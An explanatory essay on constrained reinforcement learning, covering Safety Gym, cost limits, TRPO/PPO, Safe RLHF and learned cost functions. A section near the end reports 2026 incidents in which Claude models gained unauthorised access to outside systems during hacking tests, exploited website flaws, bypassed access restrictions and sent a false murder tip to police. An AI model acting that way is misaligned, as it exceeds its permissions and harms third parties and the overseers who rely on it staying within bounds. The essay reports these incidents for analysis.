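# Safety Gym and its successors as teaching material for constrained reinforcement learning

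## Reinforcement learning with a separate cost and a limit on it

Safety Gym is a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in November 2019. Each task gives a robot a goal, such as driving to a target location, and separately counts the unsafe things the robot does on the way. Researchers use the tasks to study constrained reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to maximise reward while keeping one or more separately counted costs under set limits. In the accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to study safety during learning. A group at Peking University later rebuilt the tasks as Safety-Gymnasium and wrote OmniSafe, a collection of algorithms to run on them. Both projects added tutorials.

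### A robot crossing a room

Take a small wheeled robot that has to cross a room to a goal on the far side. Circles on the floor mark danger zones. They are only paint, so nothing stops the robot from driving over them. (Safety Gym has an element of exactly this kind, the hazard.)

The program that steers the robot is the agent. Everything it acts on, including the room and the robot's own body, is the environment. At each time step, the environment is in a state $s$, which consists of the robot's position, direction and speed, and the positions of the goal and the circles. The agent takes an action $a$, here a pair of numbers for how hard to turn and how hard to drive. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward $r$. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a teaching text on the key concepts of the field, describes the reward as a number for how good or bad the current state is. In the room,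 the reward could be how much closer the robot got to the goal during that step, plus a bonus on arrival. A robot usually has sensor readings, called an observation, instead of the full state, but the definitions are easier to follow using the full state.

A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for acting, and $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. In current work the policy is nearly always a neural network, and learning means adjusting its weights. An episode is one attempt at the task, which lasts until time runs out or something else ends it. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode.

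The underlying mathematical model is the Markov decision process. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) defines it by five parts: the set of states, the set of actions, the reward function, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and the probabilities of starting in each state. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. Whether this holds depends partly on what the designer includes in the state. If the state leaves out the robot's speed, two robots at the same spot can take the same action and end up in different places because they arrived at different speeds.

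Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big].$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions in one episode, and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all episodes the policy could produce, each weighted by its probability. Episodes differ because the policy acts partly at random and because the environment may vary, for instance in where the circles start.

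### The cost function and the limit

If the reward depends only on progress, a well-trained robot will cut through the circles whenever that is the quickest way. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function $c$, which, like the reward function, produces a number at each step. The simplest choice is an indicator cost, which is 1 on a step with an unsafe event and 0 otherwise. A robot that spends twelve steps in one circle and eight in another has an episodic cost of 20. This cost does not change its reward.

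With the expected cost $J_c(\pi)$ defined in the same way as the expected return, the CMDP problem is

$$\max_{\pi} \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

The number $d$ is the cost limit, and a person has to choose it. Papers also write it as $b$ or $\kappa$ and sometimes call it a threshold or a budget. A policy that keeps to the limit is feasible, and the goal is to find the feasible policy with the highest return. A CMDP can have several cost functions, each with its own limit, and a feasible policy must meet them all. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues combined every kind of unsafe contact into a single cost with a single limit. The CMDP model comes from Eitan Altman's 1999 monograph *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) calls it the prevalent formalism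 of the field.

Because $J_c$ is an expectation, the limit applies to the average over episodes, not to each episode. Suppose the limit $d$ is 25. One robot spends 25 steps inside the circles on every attempt. Another stays clear nine times out of ten and spends 250 steps inside them on the tenth. Both have an expected cost of 25, so both are feasible, though that doesn't settle whether they are equally safe. MASA, a different code library, instead adds up the cost of one episode and checks that total against the budget, according to its documentation page *Constrained Markov Decision Process (CMDP)*. Under that rule, the second robot fails one attempt in ten.

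Limiting the average cost can also make a random policy the best one. Suppose the room has just two routes. The straight one earns a return of 10 at a cost of 50, and the detour earns 6 at no cost. With a limit of 25, always taking the straight route exceeds the limit, and always taking the detour uses none of the allowed cost. The best policy chooses between them with equal probability at the start, which gives an average return of 8 at an average cost of exactly 25. Kushwaha and colleagues point out that the optimal policy of a CMDP may have to be random for this sort of reason, since a mixture can meet the limit exactly when a fixed choice would overshoot it or fall short.

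*Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) calls a policy "tempting" if it gets more reward than the best feasible policy but breaks the limit. Always driving straight is such a policy. If a task has no tempting policies, plain reward maximisation solves it and the limit has no effect. A useful test of constrained reinforcement learning therefore needs circles that lie in the agent's way. Ray and colleagues trained some agents without cost information partly to confirm that their tasks had tempting policies.

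### Discounted and undiscounted sums

The sums above add up every step at full weight, which makes sense only if episodes end. Stanford's course notes *0. RL Basics* give the two usual ways to keep a total finite. The process can stop after a fixed number of steps, or it can run forever with the reward at step $t$ multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1, such as 0.99, so later steps count for less.

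Papers on constrained reinforcement learning use both discounted and undiscounted sums, and a reader who misses the difference can badly misjudge a cost limit. Achiam and colleagues discount both reward and cost, as do the definitions in OmniSafe's *Mathematical Notations*. Ray and colleagues discount neither in their experiments. Xu and colleagues discount the reward but not the cost within one problem statement. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines the cost as a discounted sum over an infinite horizon but reports episodic costs against a limit of 25. The same code can also use both, with the training algorithm discounting when it estimates the value of a state and the log showing the undiscounted sum.

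A limit on the discounted sum can allow far more unsafe steps than the same limit on the plain sum. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the robot's time inside the circles is spread evenly. A limit of 25 on the plain sum then allows 25 steps inside the circles. The same limit on the discounted sum allows about 250, because the discount weights over 1,000 steps add up to about 100. Discounting also makes 25 steps inside a circle count for about 22 at the start of the episode but only about 0.15 halfway through. This is hard to defend for a robot near people, since a collision late in the episode is no milder than an early one. The plain sum is also easier to interpret, because with an indicator cost it is the number of unsafe steps.

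### Safe exploration

An agent in reinforcement learning starts with no knowledge of the task. It tries actions, observes the reward that follows, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that worked. Exploration means trying actions whose results the agent does not yet know, and some of those results will be bad. The robot in the room can learn from experience that a circle is costly only by entering one. Safe exploration means learning by trial and error without causing unacceptable harm in the process.

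None of this matters much in a simulator, where a crash wastes only a little computing time. Achiam and colleagues give the example of an industrial robot arm learning to assemble a new product in a factory, where a bad trial could damage the arm or the plant, or injure someone working nearby. Ray and colleagues acknowledged that most training at the time took place in simulation, but they expected that to change for problems that are hard to simulate, especially those involving people. Their argument that safe exploration is urgent relies on that forecast.

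The CMDP problem defines which policy is best, but a training procedure could break the limit thousands of times on the way to that policy. Xu and colleagues therefore distinguish safe deployment, which requires only the final policy to keep to the limit, from safe exploration, which requires every policy $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots, \pi_K$ that the agent passes through during training to do so. Suppose a robot trains for 1,000 episodes, with an episodic cost of 100 for the first 200 and 20 from then on. With a limit of 25, the final policy is feasible, but the average cost over the whole run is 36, and 20,000 of the 36,000 unsafe steps happen in the first 200 episodes.

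Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the CMDP framework does not by itself provide a way to achieve safe exploration or to measure it. To measure it, they score the total cost an agent incurs during training as well as the cost of the finished policy. Achieving safe exploration remains a largely unsolved problem. Kushwaha and colleagues list learning without any constraint violations among the field's open problems, because it seems to require either very cautious exploration, which slows learning and can trap the agent in a poor policy, or advance knowledge such as a model of how the robot moves.

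### TRPO and PPO

Linear programming finds the optimal policy exactly for a small CMDP with known probabilities. It is impractical for a robot whose position and speed vary continuously, so researchers start with a neural network that acts almost randomly and improve it in small steps. The size of each step matters because the agent gathers its data with the current policy, and those data become a poor guide once the policy has changed a lot. Two standard algorithms handle this problem differently, and most of the constrained methods that learners meet extend one of them.

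*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced TRPO, an algorithm that runs the current policy and estimates the advantage of each action, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average from that state. TRPO then makes the better actions more likely, while keeping the average KL divergence between the old and new policies, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ, below a threshold $\delta$. The underlying theory guarantees that the return never falls from one update to the next. The practical algorithm approximates that theory and usually, though not always, improves steadily.

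*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduces proximal policy optimization (PPO), which aims for the same stability with simpler code. PPO computes the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one and clips it to a range, typically 0.8 to 1.2, so that the objective stops increasing when the policy moves beyond that range in a favourable direction. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, the clipped objective averaged 0.82, while the same objective without clipping or any other limit on policy changes averaged −0.39.

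Neither algorithm takes cost into account. TRPO solves a constrained problem at each update, which can confuse a newcomer, but its threshold $\delta$ limits how far the policy moves in one step and is unrelated to danger zones or the cost limit $d$. A Lagrangian method subtracts the cost from the reward, using a weight that is adjusted during training. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), introduced by Achiam and colleagues, adds the cost limit to each TRPO-style update.

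### Benchmark suites and algorithm libraries

A benchmark suite is a fixed set of environments on which researchers can test their methods and compare results. An algorithm library is a collection of learning methods in working code. In the running example, the suite contains the room, the circles, the physics of the robot, and the functions that compute reward and cost. The library contains PPO, TRPO and their constrained variants. Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium are suites, and OmniSafe is a library. Ji and colleagues released the "environment suite" Safety-Gymnasium together with Safe Policy Optimization (SafePO), a library of 16 algorithms. The terms are sometimes used more loosely, as when Safety-Gymnasium's documentation page *About Safe RL* calls the suite a "benchmark environment library".

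In Safety Gym, the learning code interacts with the environment through one function call, `env.step(action)`. It passes in an action and gets back an observation, a reward, a flag for the end of the episode, and a dictionary named `info` that holds the cost. Ordinary reinforcement learning environments use the same call but don't return a cost. An algorithm that doesn't read `info` will therefore run on Safety Gym, but it will learn as if the circles were not there.

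Ray and colleagues supplied the cost at each step but deliberately left the cost limit $d$ to the person who designs the system, so it is set in the library, not the suite. Two students running the same algorithm on the same task are therefore solving different problems if one sets the limit to 25 and the other to 5.

The choice of library can matter even when the task, algorithm and limit are the same. Ji and colleagues ran three implementations of CPO on a task in which a car drives to goals among hazards, with a cost limit of 25. They report costs of 1.25, 1.63 and 2.49 times the limit, and returns ranging from 0.46 to 0.94 times that of unconstrained PPO. The implementation with the highest return also had the highest cost.

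## OpenAI's 2019 case for constrained reinforcement learning as the standard

When Safety Gym came out, researchers studying safe exploration disagreed about what "safe" meant. Some called an agent safe if it never entered a state that a person had labelled unsafe, others if it could undo all its mistakes, and others if its returns varied little. Ray and colleagues wanted the field to settle on constrained reinforcement learning. They argued that designers should state safety requirements separately from the task and that a limit on a cost is the natural way to state them, but they did not argue for any particular algorithm.

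They supported the first claim by appealing to systems safety, the engineering discipline behind NASA's safety standards. In that discipline, making a system safe means identifying hazards, the circumstances that lead to harm, and keeping the system away from them. Such a requirement does not depend on how well the system does its job. For example, a robot arm must not strike a person, no matter how many widgets it assembles an hour.

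This claim is about design, not about what a reward can express. Ray and colleagues cite the reward hypothesis, the idea that a reward function can describe any goal or purpose. If the hypothesis is true, some single reward would produce a safe robot. Most of their argument concerns why that reward is hard to find.

### The driver and the fine

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post that announced the release, uses the example of a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning the designer sets the fine before training and leaves it there. The post has no figures, so suppose that the car can learn two ways of driving. Reckless driving completes 12 trips a day with 4 collisions on average, and careful driving completes 8 trips with 0.5. If $p$ is the pay per trip and $f$ the fine per collision, careful driving earns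 more when

$$8p - 0.5f > 12p - 4f, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad f > \tfrac{8}{7}p.$$

For careful driving to earn more than reckless driving, the fine must exceed $11.43 at $10 a trip and $22.86 at $20 a trip. A $15 fine would therefore produce a careful car at the lower rate and a reckless one at the higher, even though nobody's view of collisions had changed. A limit of one collision a day rules out constant reckless driving at any rate of pay.

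A fine can also be too high. A parked car earns nothing but pays no fines, so at $10 a trip, parking is more profitable than careful driving once the fine passes $160. Ray and colleagues write that an agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing at all if it is too severe. They note that both problems occurred in earlier experiments, including those of Achiam and colleagues.

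OpenAI's formal statement of the problem is that no invertible map connects the desired level of safety to the correct penalty, at least none that a designer can check before running the algorithm. In the example, every fine below $11.43 produces 4 collisions a day and every fine from $11.43 to $160 produces 0.5, so no fine reliably produces an average of one. The designer could calculate the $11.43 threshold only because the example gave the trips and collisions for each way of driving. In practice, those numbers come from training.

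The example makes choosing a fine look fairly easy, since a guess of $50 produces careful driving at both rates of pay. The premise matters more when an agent can choose among many policies that differ slightly in speed and risk, because then each change in the penalty changes the result. Even then, a designer could train several agents with different penalties and keep the best. So the premise shows only that finding a good penalty takes trial and error, which is a problem if the trials involve real collisions.

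A limit is easier to choose than a penalty because it is measured in units of the harm itself. People who know nothing about reward functions can discuss how many collisions a day are acceptable, and anyone can count afterwards whether the car kept to the limit. OpenAI described the difference as "we pick outcomes" and let the algorithm find the trade-off. But the designer still has to choose and justify the number, and Ray and colleagues offer no method for selecting it. A sensible choice also requires some knowledge of what the agent can achieve. With a limit of 0.3 collisions a day, even the careful driver is over the limit, and the car has to stay parked two days in five to meet it.

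### Collisions during training

According to Ray and colleagues, a fixed penalty has a second fault. Even if it eventually leads to a safe policy, it doesn't account for the need to be safe during training. They write that stating safety requirements as constraints, and keeping to those constraints during exploration, solves both problems. Keeping to the constraints during exploration matters most, because stating a constraint does not prevent early accidents. The procedure in OpenAI's post reacts to accidents after they happen. If the car has too many, the designer raises the fine until it no longer does.

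In the example, this procedure starts with a fine of zero and a limit of one collision a day. Each evening, the fine rises by $2 for every collision above the limit or falls by $2 for every collision below it. We assume that the car always drives in whichever way earns more at the current fine, and that each day it has the average number of collisions for that way of driving.

At $10 a trip, the car drives recklessly for two days, which raises the fine to $12. It drives carefully on the third day, and the fine falls to $11. That is just under the threshold, so the car drives recklessly again on the fourth day and the fine rises to $17. It then drives carefully for six days and recklessly for one, and this seven-day cycle repeats. Each cycle contains seven collisions, so the car averages one a day, which meets its limit.

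At $20 a trip the car ends up in the same cycle, but it drives recklessly for the first four days instead of the first two. Under the limit, pay therefore affects how many collisions happen before the car reaches that cycle, but not the cycle itself. A real agent would do worse because it would learn to drive carefully gradually, not overnight. A fixed fine of $50 would have made careful driving the better-paid choice from the first day. Ray and colleagues are right that a fixed penalty doesn't guarantee safety during training, but neither does an adjustable one, which can be worse if it starts low.

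### The saturation point

Ray and colleagues' remaining premise is that a safety requirement generally has a saturation point, where the system satisfies it and reducing cost further no longer makes the system usefully safer. In constrained reinforcement learning, a limit on cost marks that point. They accept that their arguments for separating task and safety apply equally well to multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from several objectives at once and the designer looks for a good compromise among them. They prefer constraints because the multi-objective formulation has no standard equivalent of the limit.

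Saturation is plausible for a motor's temperature or a bridge's load, where values below the tolerance do no damage, but a day with no collisions is better than a day with one. Under a limit of one, the best policy for the car is to drive carefully six days out of seven and recklessly on the seventh, since that uses up the allowance. If each collision does $100 of damage and each trip earns $10, the reckless days bring in an extra $5.71 a day on average and cause an extra $50 of damage. A fixed fine of $100 per collision would have prevented this, and a price is a better guide than a limit wherever people can put a price on the harm.

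Ray and colleagues do not consistently hold to the premise that reducing cost below the limit brings no further benefit. Their measure of safety during training counts all the cost an agent incurs, not just the part above the limit, on the grounds that equal sums of cost typically carry equal risk. If that is true, cost below the limit matters as much as cost above it.

### Reversibility and risk measures

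Ray and colleagues briefly reject two rival definitions of safety. One treats an agent as safe if it can always return from any state it enters, so that every mistake is reversible. They accept this as a good rule of thumb for some robots, but object that it forbids good irreversible actions along with bad ones. For example, a robot's job may be to glue parts together, which it cannot undo. The rule can also be too lenient, since it allows a car to speed past a school if the car can slow down afterwards. They don't discuss one advantage of the rule, which is that nobody has to list the hazards in advance.

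The other family of definitions depends only on the return from a single fixed reward. An agent might count as safe if its return never falls during training, varies little, or stays above some minimum. Ray and colleagues object that all of these confuse doing the task well with doing it safely. In the car example, at $10 a trip and a fine of $5, reckless driving nets $100 a day and careful driving $77.50. A rule that the car must earn at least $80 would permit the reckless driving and forbid the careful driving. This objection seems to me the most secure step in the argument, though it only counts against risk measures on a combined reward. The same measures work well on a separate cost, and Ray and colleagues mention such constraints as extensions of the framework.

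### Does a constraint only move the alignment problem?

Ray and colleagues address why many safety researchers in 2019 did not regard constraints as important. These researchers thought constraints move the alignment problem without solving it. That problem is how to ensure that an agent behaves as its user intends, and in reinforcement learning it shows up mainly as reward functions that look correct but lead to behaviour nobody wanted. Constrained reinforcement learning still needs a reward function and usually a cost function as well, and an error in either can produce an unsafe agent. For instance, if the car's cost function counts only collisions, a car that forces other drivers off the road without touching them has a cost of zero.

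Much alignment research at the time tried to learn objectives from human data, such as people's choices between two examples of behaviour, instead of specifying them by hand. Ray and colleagues argued that constraints are compatible with this work because the same techniques can learn a cost function. They also conjectured that splitting the specification into "do"s and "don't"s would help agents satisfy safety requirements more reliably and make those requirements easier to learn and to transfer between tasks. For example, a cost for striking a human applies whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling widgets is of little use when the robot assembles something else.

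A cost function learned from people is only as good as their judgements and the examples they saw. Ray and colleagues therefore concede that the alignment problem has moved to the cost function, but they claim it is easier to solve there. They had no experiments on this in 2019, and OpenAI's post listed combining constraints with human preferences among its open problems.

### Safe RLHF

The most prominent attempt at that combination came from work on language models. Developers commonly tune these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer, and developers then train the language model to score highly on the reward model. A single preference has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. For example, refusing to answer a dangerous question is safe but unhelpful.

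Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, split the two. The work comes from Peking University and shares several authors with Safety-Gymnasium. Crowdworkers ranked each pair of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also marked each response as safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant free of risk in all of 14 categories of harm. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model $R$. The harmlessness rankings and the safety marks trained a cost model $C$, which learned to give the more harmful response of a pair the higher score and to put unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below. The language model then faced a constrained problem,

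$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[R(y,x)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(y,x)] + d \le 0,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the model's response, and $d$ a number the designers choose to make the limit stricter or looser. They would have preferred to require a cost below zero for every single response, but found that hard to guarantee and settled for the average.

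The algorithm penalizes cost with an adjustable weight, the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) credits this update rule to Ray and colleagues.

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human judges also found the final model much more helpful. Both improvements reflect the whole procedure, including fresh data in each round and prompts that researchers wrote to provoke harmful answers, so the drop in harmful responses can't be credited to the constraint alone.

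Two smaller comparisons bear more directly on the 2019 premises, the first on the separation of task and safety. Crowdworkers agreed with one another 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. The gain is modest, but it supports the idea that people find the separate questions easier. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes a dataset of such separate judgements, also reports that scores from the helpfulness reward model were not significantly correlated with whether people had marked a response safe. A reward for helpfulness evidently carries little information about safety, so designers have to get that information elsewhere.

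In the second comparison, Dai and colleagues tested a fixed penalty by training models with seven different weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 and below sacrificed harmlessness, and weights of 5 and above sacrificed helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still fell short of the adjusted multiplier when GPT-4 judged the responses. This is the difficulty that Ray and colleagues described, though the test included no weight between 2 and 5, and a finer search might have closed some of the gap.

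The experiment is less reassuring about the objection. The cost model put 95.62% of test responses on the correct side of zero in the first round, but only about 85% in the second and third. A language model trained against such a cost model can meet the limit as the cost model measures it while still producing harmful responses. Human judges found few harmful responses in the end, but the cost model's scores alone could not have established that.

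Researchers are still building on the method. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends it to models that handle images as well as text. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) trades reward against cost while the language model generates its response, without changing the model's weights. It also lists several successors that replace the limit on average cost with stricter guarantees. The separation of reward from cost has lasted better than the adjustable multiplier, since *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty.

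A fixed penalty can enforce a limit if it applies only to the excess. Suppose the car pays nothing for an average of up to one collision a day and a fixed charge for anything beyond that. At $10 a trip, any charge above $11.43 holds the car at exactly one collision, and a charge of $1,000 does no more harm than one of $12. The designer needs to know only that the penalty is large enough. Ray and colleagues' objection applies to the usual penalties, which charged for every unsafe event, but has less force against a penalty on the excess alone.

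### Cost functions learned from feedback

Language models can't be used to test whether a learned cost carries over from one robot or task to another. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) came closer to such a test in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, using tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. Their agent knows the cost limit but not the cost function. An evaluator watches a stretch of the agent's behaviour and labels it unsafe if anything unsafe happened. Each step gets the label of its stretch, and a neural network learns from many such labels which steps made the stretches unsafe. The algorithm gives a step a cost of 1 if it appears more often in unsafe stretches than in safe ones.

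The method errs on the side of caution. It can assign a cost to a harmless step because that step often occurs near a dangerous one, but with enough feedback it will not treat a dangerous step as harmless. In 7 of 11 tasks, the agent earned at least about 80% of the return of the best agent that knew the true cost. In one task, Point, a simple robot that can only turn and move forward or backward, has to reach goals among hazards. The agent earned a return of 24.65 on this task at a cost of 35.08, under a limit of 40, while the best agent with the true cost earned 26.16 at a cost of 34.19.

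To test transfer, Chirra and colleagues took the cost function learned with Point and used it to train Doggo, a four-legged robot, on the same task. Doggo earned a return of 1.20 with the transferred cost function and 1.45 with the true one, and its cost was slightly lower with the transferred one. I would not rely very heavily on this result, because both returns are tiny beside Point's, so Doggo hardly learned the task in either case. Also, the 2019 conjecture was about changing the task, but this test kept the task the same and changed the robot's body.

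Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, also treated the limit as unknown. Their method, TraCeS, receives only a safe or unsafe label for a whole stretch of behaviour. A network gives every step a score between 0 and 1, and the product of the scores is the estimated probability that the stretch was safe, so a low score marks a step at which that probability fell sharply. In the experiments, the sharpest falls typically came just as the running total of unsafe steps passed 25, the true limit, which the network was not given.

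On all 12 tasks, the policies kept their average cost within that true limit. They usually earned less return than an agent that knew both the cost and the limit, by about 7% on one of the simpler tasks and 21% on one in which a simulated two-legged cheetah runs under a speed limit. The designers still had to choose a limit themselves, the share of the agent's behaviour that should be safe, and they set it at 90%.

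In both projects, a script with access to the true cost function produced the labels instead of human evaluators, so the labels had none of the mistakes and disagreements that people would introduce. On the goal-reaching and box-pushing tasks, Chirra and colleagues needed a label for every step. TraCeS used about 2,700 to 5,800 labelled stretches per task on the eight tasks for which Low and Kumar give counts in their main results, in addition to an existing dataset for its initial training. These experiments show that an algorithm can recover a cost function that someone has already written down. They don't show whether it can recover one that exists only in people's heads, which is a harder problem because people disagree about what is safe. The annotators in Safe RLHF agreed on safety about two times in three.

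### The forecast of training in the real world

The 2019 argument was urgent because it forecast that training would move from simulators to the real world. By 2026 a version of the problem it anticipated had appeared, though more with language models that browse the web and run code than with robots.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the open internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, some of them from reinforcement learning environments, and found no other case of similar severity.

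A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported milder behaviour on live websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), one model was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, and on July 18 it sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that the police criticised the company for taking two months to tell them about the incident.

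The forecast was about half right. Systems under development do now affect people outside the laboratory, and simulation is a less reliable barrier than it seemed in 2019. But these incidents happened during evaluations and internal use, not during the deliberate real-world training that Ray and colleagues had in mind. In the hacking cases, the developers had intended to use a simulation. In response to the October findings, Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, a move back towards isolation.

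The false tip also illustrates the old objection to constraints. A cost limit could have discouraged it only if the cost function counted submitting false information to the police as an unsafe event. A designer writing a cost function for a web-browsing agent might well not have thought of that, and a learned cost function would have needed similar examples that people had already marked as unsafe.

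## What Safety Gym contains and how it scores an agent

Safety Gym's cost functions count only events that a few lines of code can detect, such as a robot entering a marked circle or touching a fragile object. Because nobody has to judge whether an event was unsafe, researchers can set aside the problem of specifying costs and concentrate on the algorithms. The software consists of a builder, which assembles an environment from a list of settings, and a suite of 27 environments that Ray and colleagues made with the builder. Both run on MuJoCo, a physics simulator.

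### Robots, tasks and things to avoid

The suite has three robots. Point moves on a flat plane, with one control for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two separately driven wheels and a free-rolling third, so even driving straight requires coordinating both controls. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, twelve in all. Ray and colleagues designed Doggo so that random actions keep it upright and moving, which gives an untrained agent something to learn from.

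Every control takes a number from −1 to 1. Ray and colleagues warn that this scaling may not be the best choice and can affect safety methods that replace a dangerous action with the nearest safe one, because the scaling determines which action is nearest.

Safety Gym also has three tasks. In Goal, the robot drives into a green circle, and a new circle then appears elsewhere. In Button, it presses whichever of several buttons is highlighted. In Push, it moves a yellow box into the green circle. All 27 environments reward progress at every step and add a bonus for each success.

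Five kinds of element can carry a cost:

- Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot should not enter.
- Vases are light blocks that it should not touch or move.
- Pillars are fixed obstacles that it should not touch.
- Buttons carry a cost when the robot presses the wrong one.
- Gremlins are blocks that travel in small circles, and the robot has to keep out of their way.

Each combination of robot and task comes in three levels of difficulty.

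| Task | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | no costs | hazards | more hazards, and vases |
| Button | no costs | hazards, gremlins, wrong buttons | more hazards and gremlins, wrong buttons |
| Push | no costs | hazards | more hazards, and pillars |

The nine level 0 environments are for debugging. If an agent can't learn to reach a goal in an empty room, its failure among hazards doesn't show how well it handles constraints. The other 18 environments are the benchmark for constrained reinforcement learning.

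Goal1 also contains one vase and Push1 one pillar, but hitting either incurs no cost. Ray and colleagues suggest testing how quickly an agent adapts to new safety requirements by training it on level 1 of a task and then moving it to level 2. An agent that has learned on Goal1 that hitting vases incurs no cost would have to unlearn this on Goal2.

### Simulated lidar

The robot detects the objects around it with a simulated version of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with a laser. MuJoCo can trace rays as a real lidar does, but Safety Gym's default "pseudo-lidar" instead goes through the list of objects, calculates the direction and distance of each, and fills in the readings. Each kind of object has its own ring of readings, so the robot doesn't have to work out whether a nearby object is a vase or a goal.

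The details are easiest to follow in the code that zifanwu (2024), in *CAL*, released for a newer algorithm, because it includes a full but modified copy of Safety Gym. In the benchmark environments, each ring has 16 sectors of 22.5 degrees and a range of 3 metres. An object at distance $x$ gives its sector a reading of

$$\frac{\max(0,\; 3 - x)}{3},$$

which is 0 at the edge of the range and 1 when the object is at the robot's centre. If a sector contains several objects of the same kind, only the nearest one counts.

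A hazard 1.2 metres away at an angle of 30 degrees produces a reading of 0.6 in its sector, which runs from 22.5 to 45 degrees. The code also adds a weaker signal to the sectors on either side, in this example 0.4 on the side nearer the hazard and 0.2 on the other. Without these signals, a small turn of the robot could make a reading vanish from one sector and appear at full strength in the next. They also help the robot locate an object within a sector, according to OpenAI's README for the package, as reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms.

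In PointGoal1, the Goal task at level 1 with the Point robot, the lidar rings for the goal, the hazards and the vase supply 48 numbers, and four motion sensors supply another 12. The agent observes only these 60 numbers, which do not include the cost. The lidar measures the distance to a hazard's centre, and hazards in this task have a radius of 0.2 metres, so a reading above about 0.93 means that the robot is inside one. The agent has to learn that threshold from the costs it incurs.

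### Random layouts

Safety Gym rearranges the objects at the start of every episode. Ray and colleagues were concerned that agents could do well on many earlier benchmarks without generalising at all. Random layouts force an agent to respond to its sensors instead of memorising one safe path. The suite has no separate set of layouts for testing, but researchers can make one with the environment builder.

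*engine.py*, the file that contains the builder, places the objects one at a time. Each has a "keepout" radius, and the distance between two objects must be at least the sum of their radii. The code tries up to 100 random positions for an object. If none works, it discards the whole layout and starts again, and after 10,000 failed layouts it stops with an error. It also checks the cost before the first step and does not start the episode if the robot is already doing something unsafe.

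For PointGoal1, the settings in zifanwu's copy put eight hazards and one vase in a square 3 metres wide. The robot always starts well outside the hazards, at least 0.58 metres from the centre of each. The goal and a hazard can overlap by at most 1.5 centimetres, so the robot never has to enter a hazard to finish. Two hazards can overlap by 4 centimetres and form a longer barrier, but the robot can still drive around it.

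These settings matter because people can change them without changing an environment's name. Random layouts are on by default in OpenAI's code but off by default in zifanwu's copy. That copy's version of Button2 also has no gremlins, although Ray and colleagues describe Button2 as having more gremlins than Button1. According to the README for the newer algorithm, all the methods in its comparison ran on the modified version, so that comparison is fair. But those scores aren't directly comparable with the 2019 ones, because the tasks are different despite having the same names.

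### One step of PointGoal1

At each step the agent passes two numbers to the environment, one for turning and one for driving. The code clips them to the permitted range and runs ten physics steps with the same action. It calculates the reward and the cost only after the tenth physics step, so a brief contact that begins and ends within those ten steps goes uncounted.

The reward for each step is how many metres closer the robot has moved to the goal. If the robot starts a step 1.20 metres from the goal's centre and ends it 1.18 metres away, the reward is 0.02. Moving away by the same amount gives a reward of −0.02. When the robot's centre comes within 0.3 metres of the goal's centre, the code adds 1 to the reward and moves the goal.

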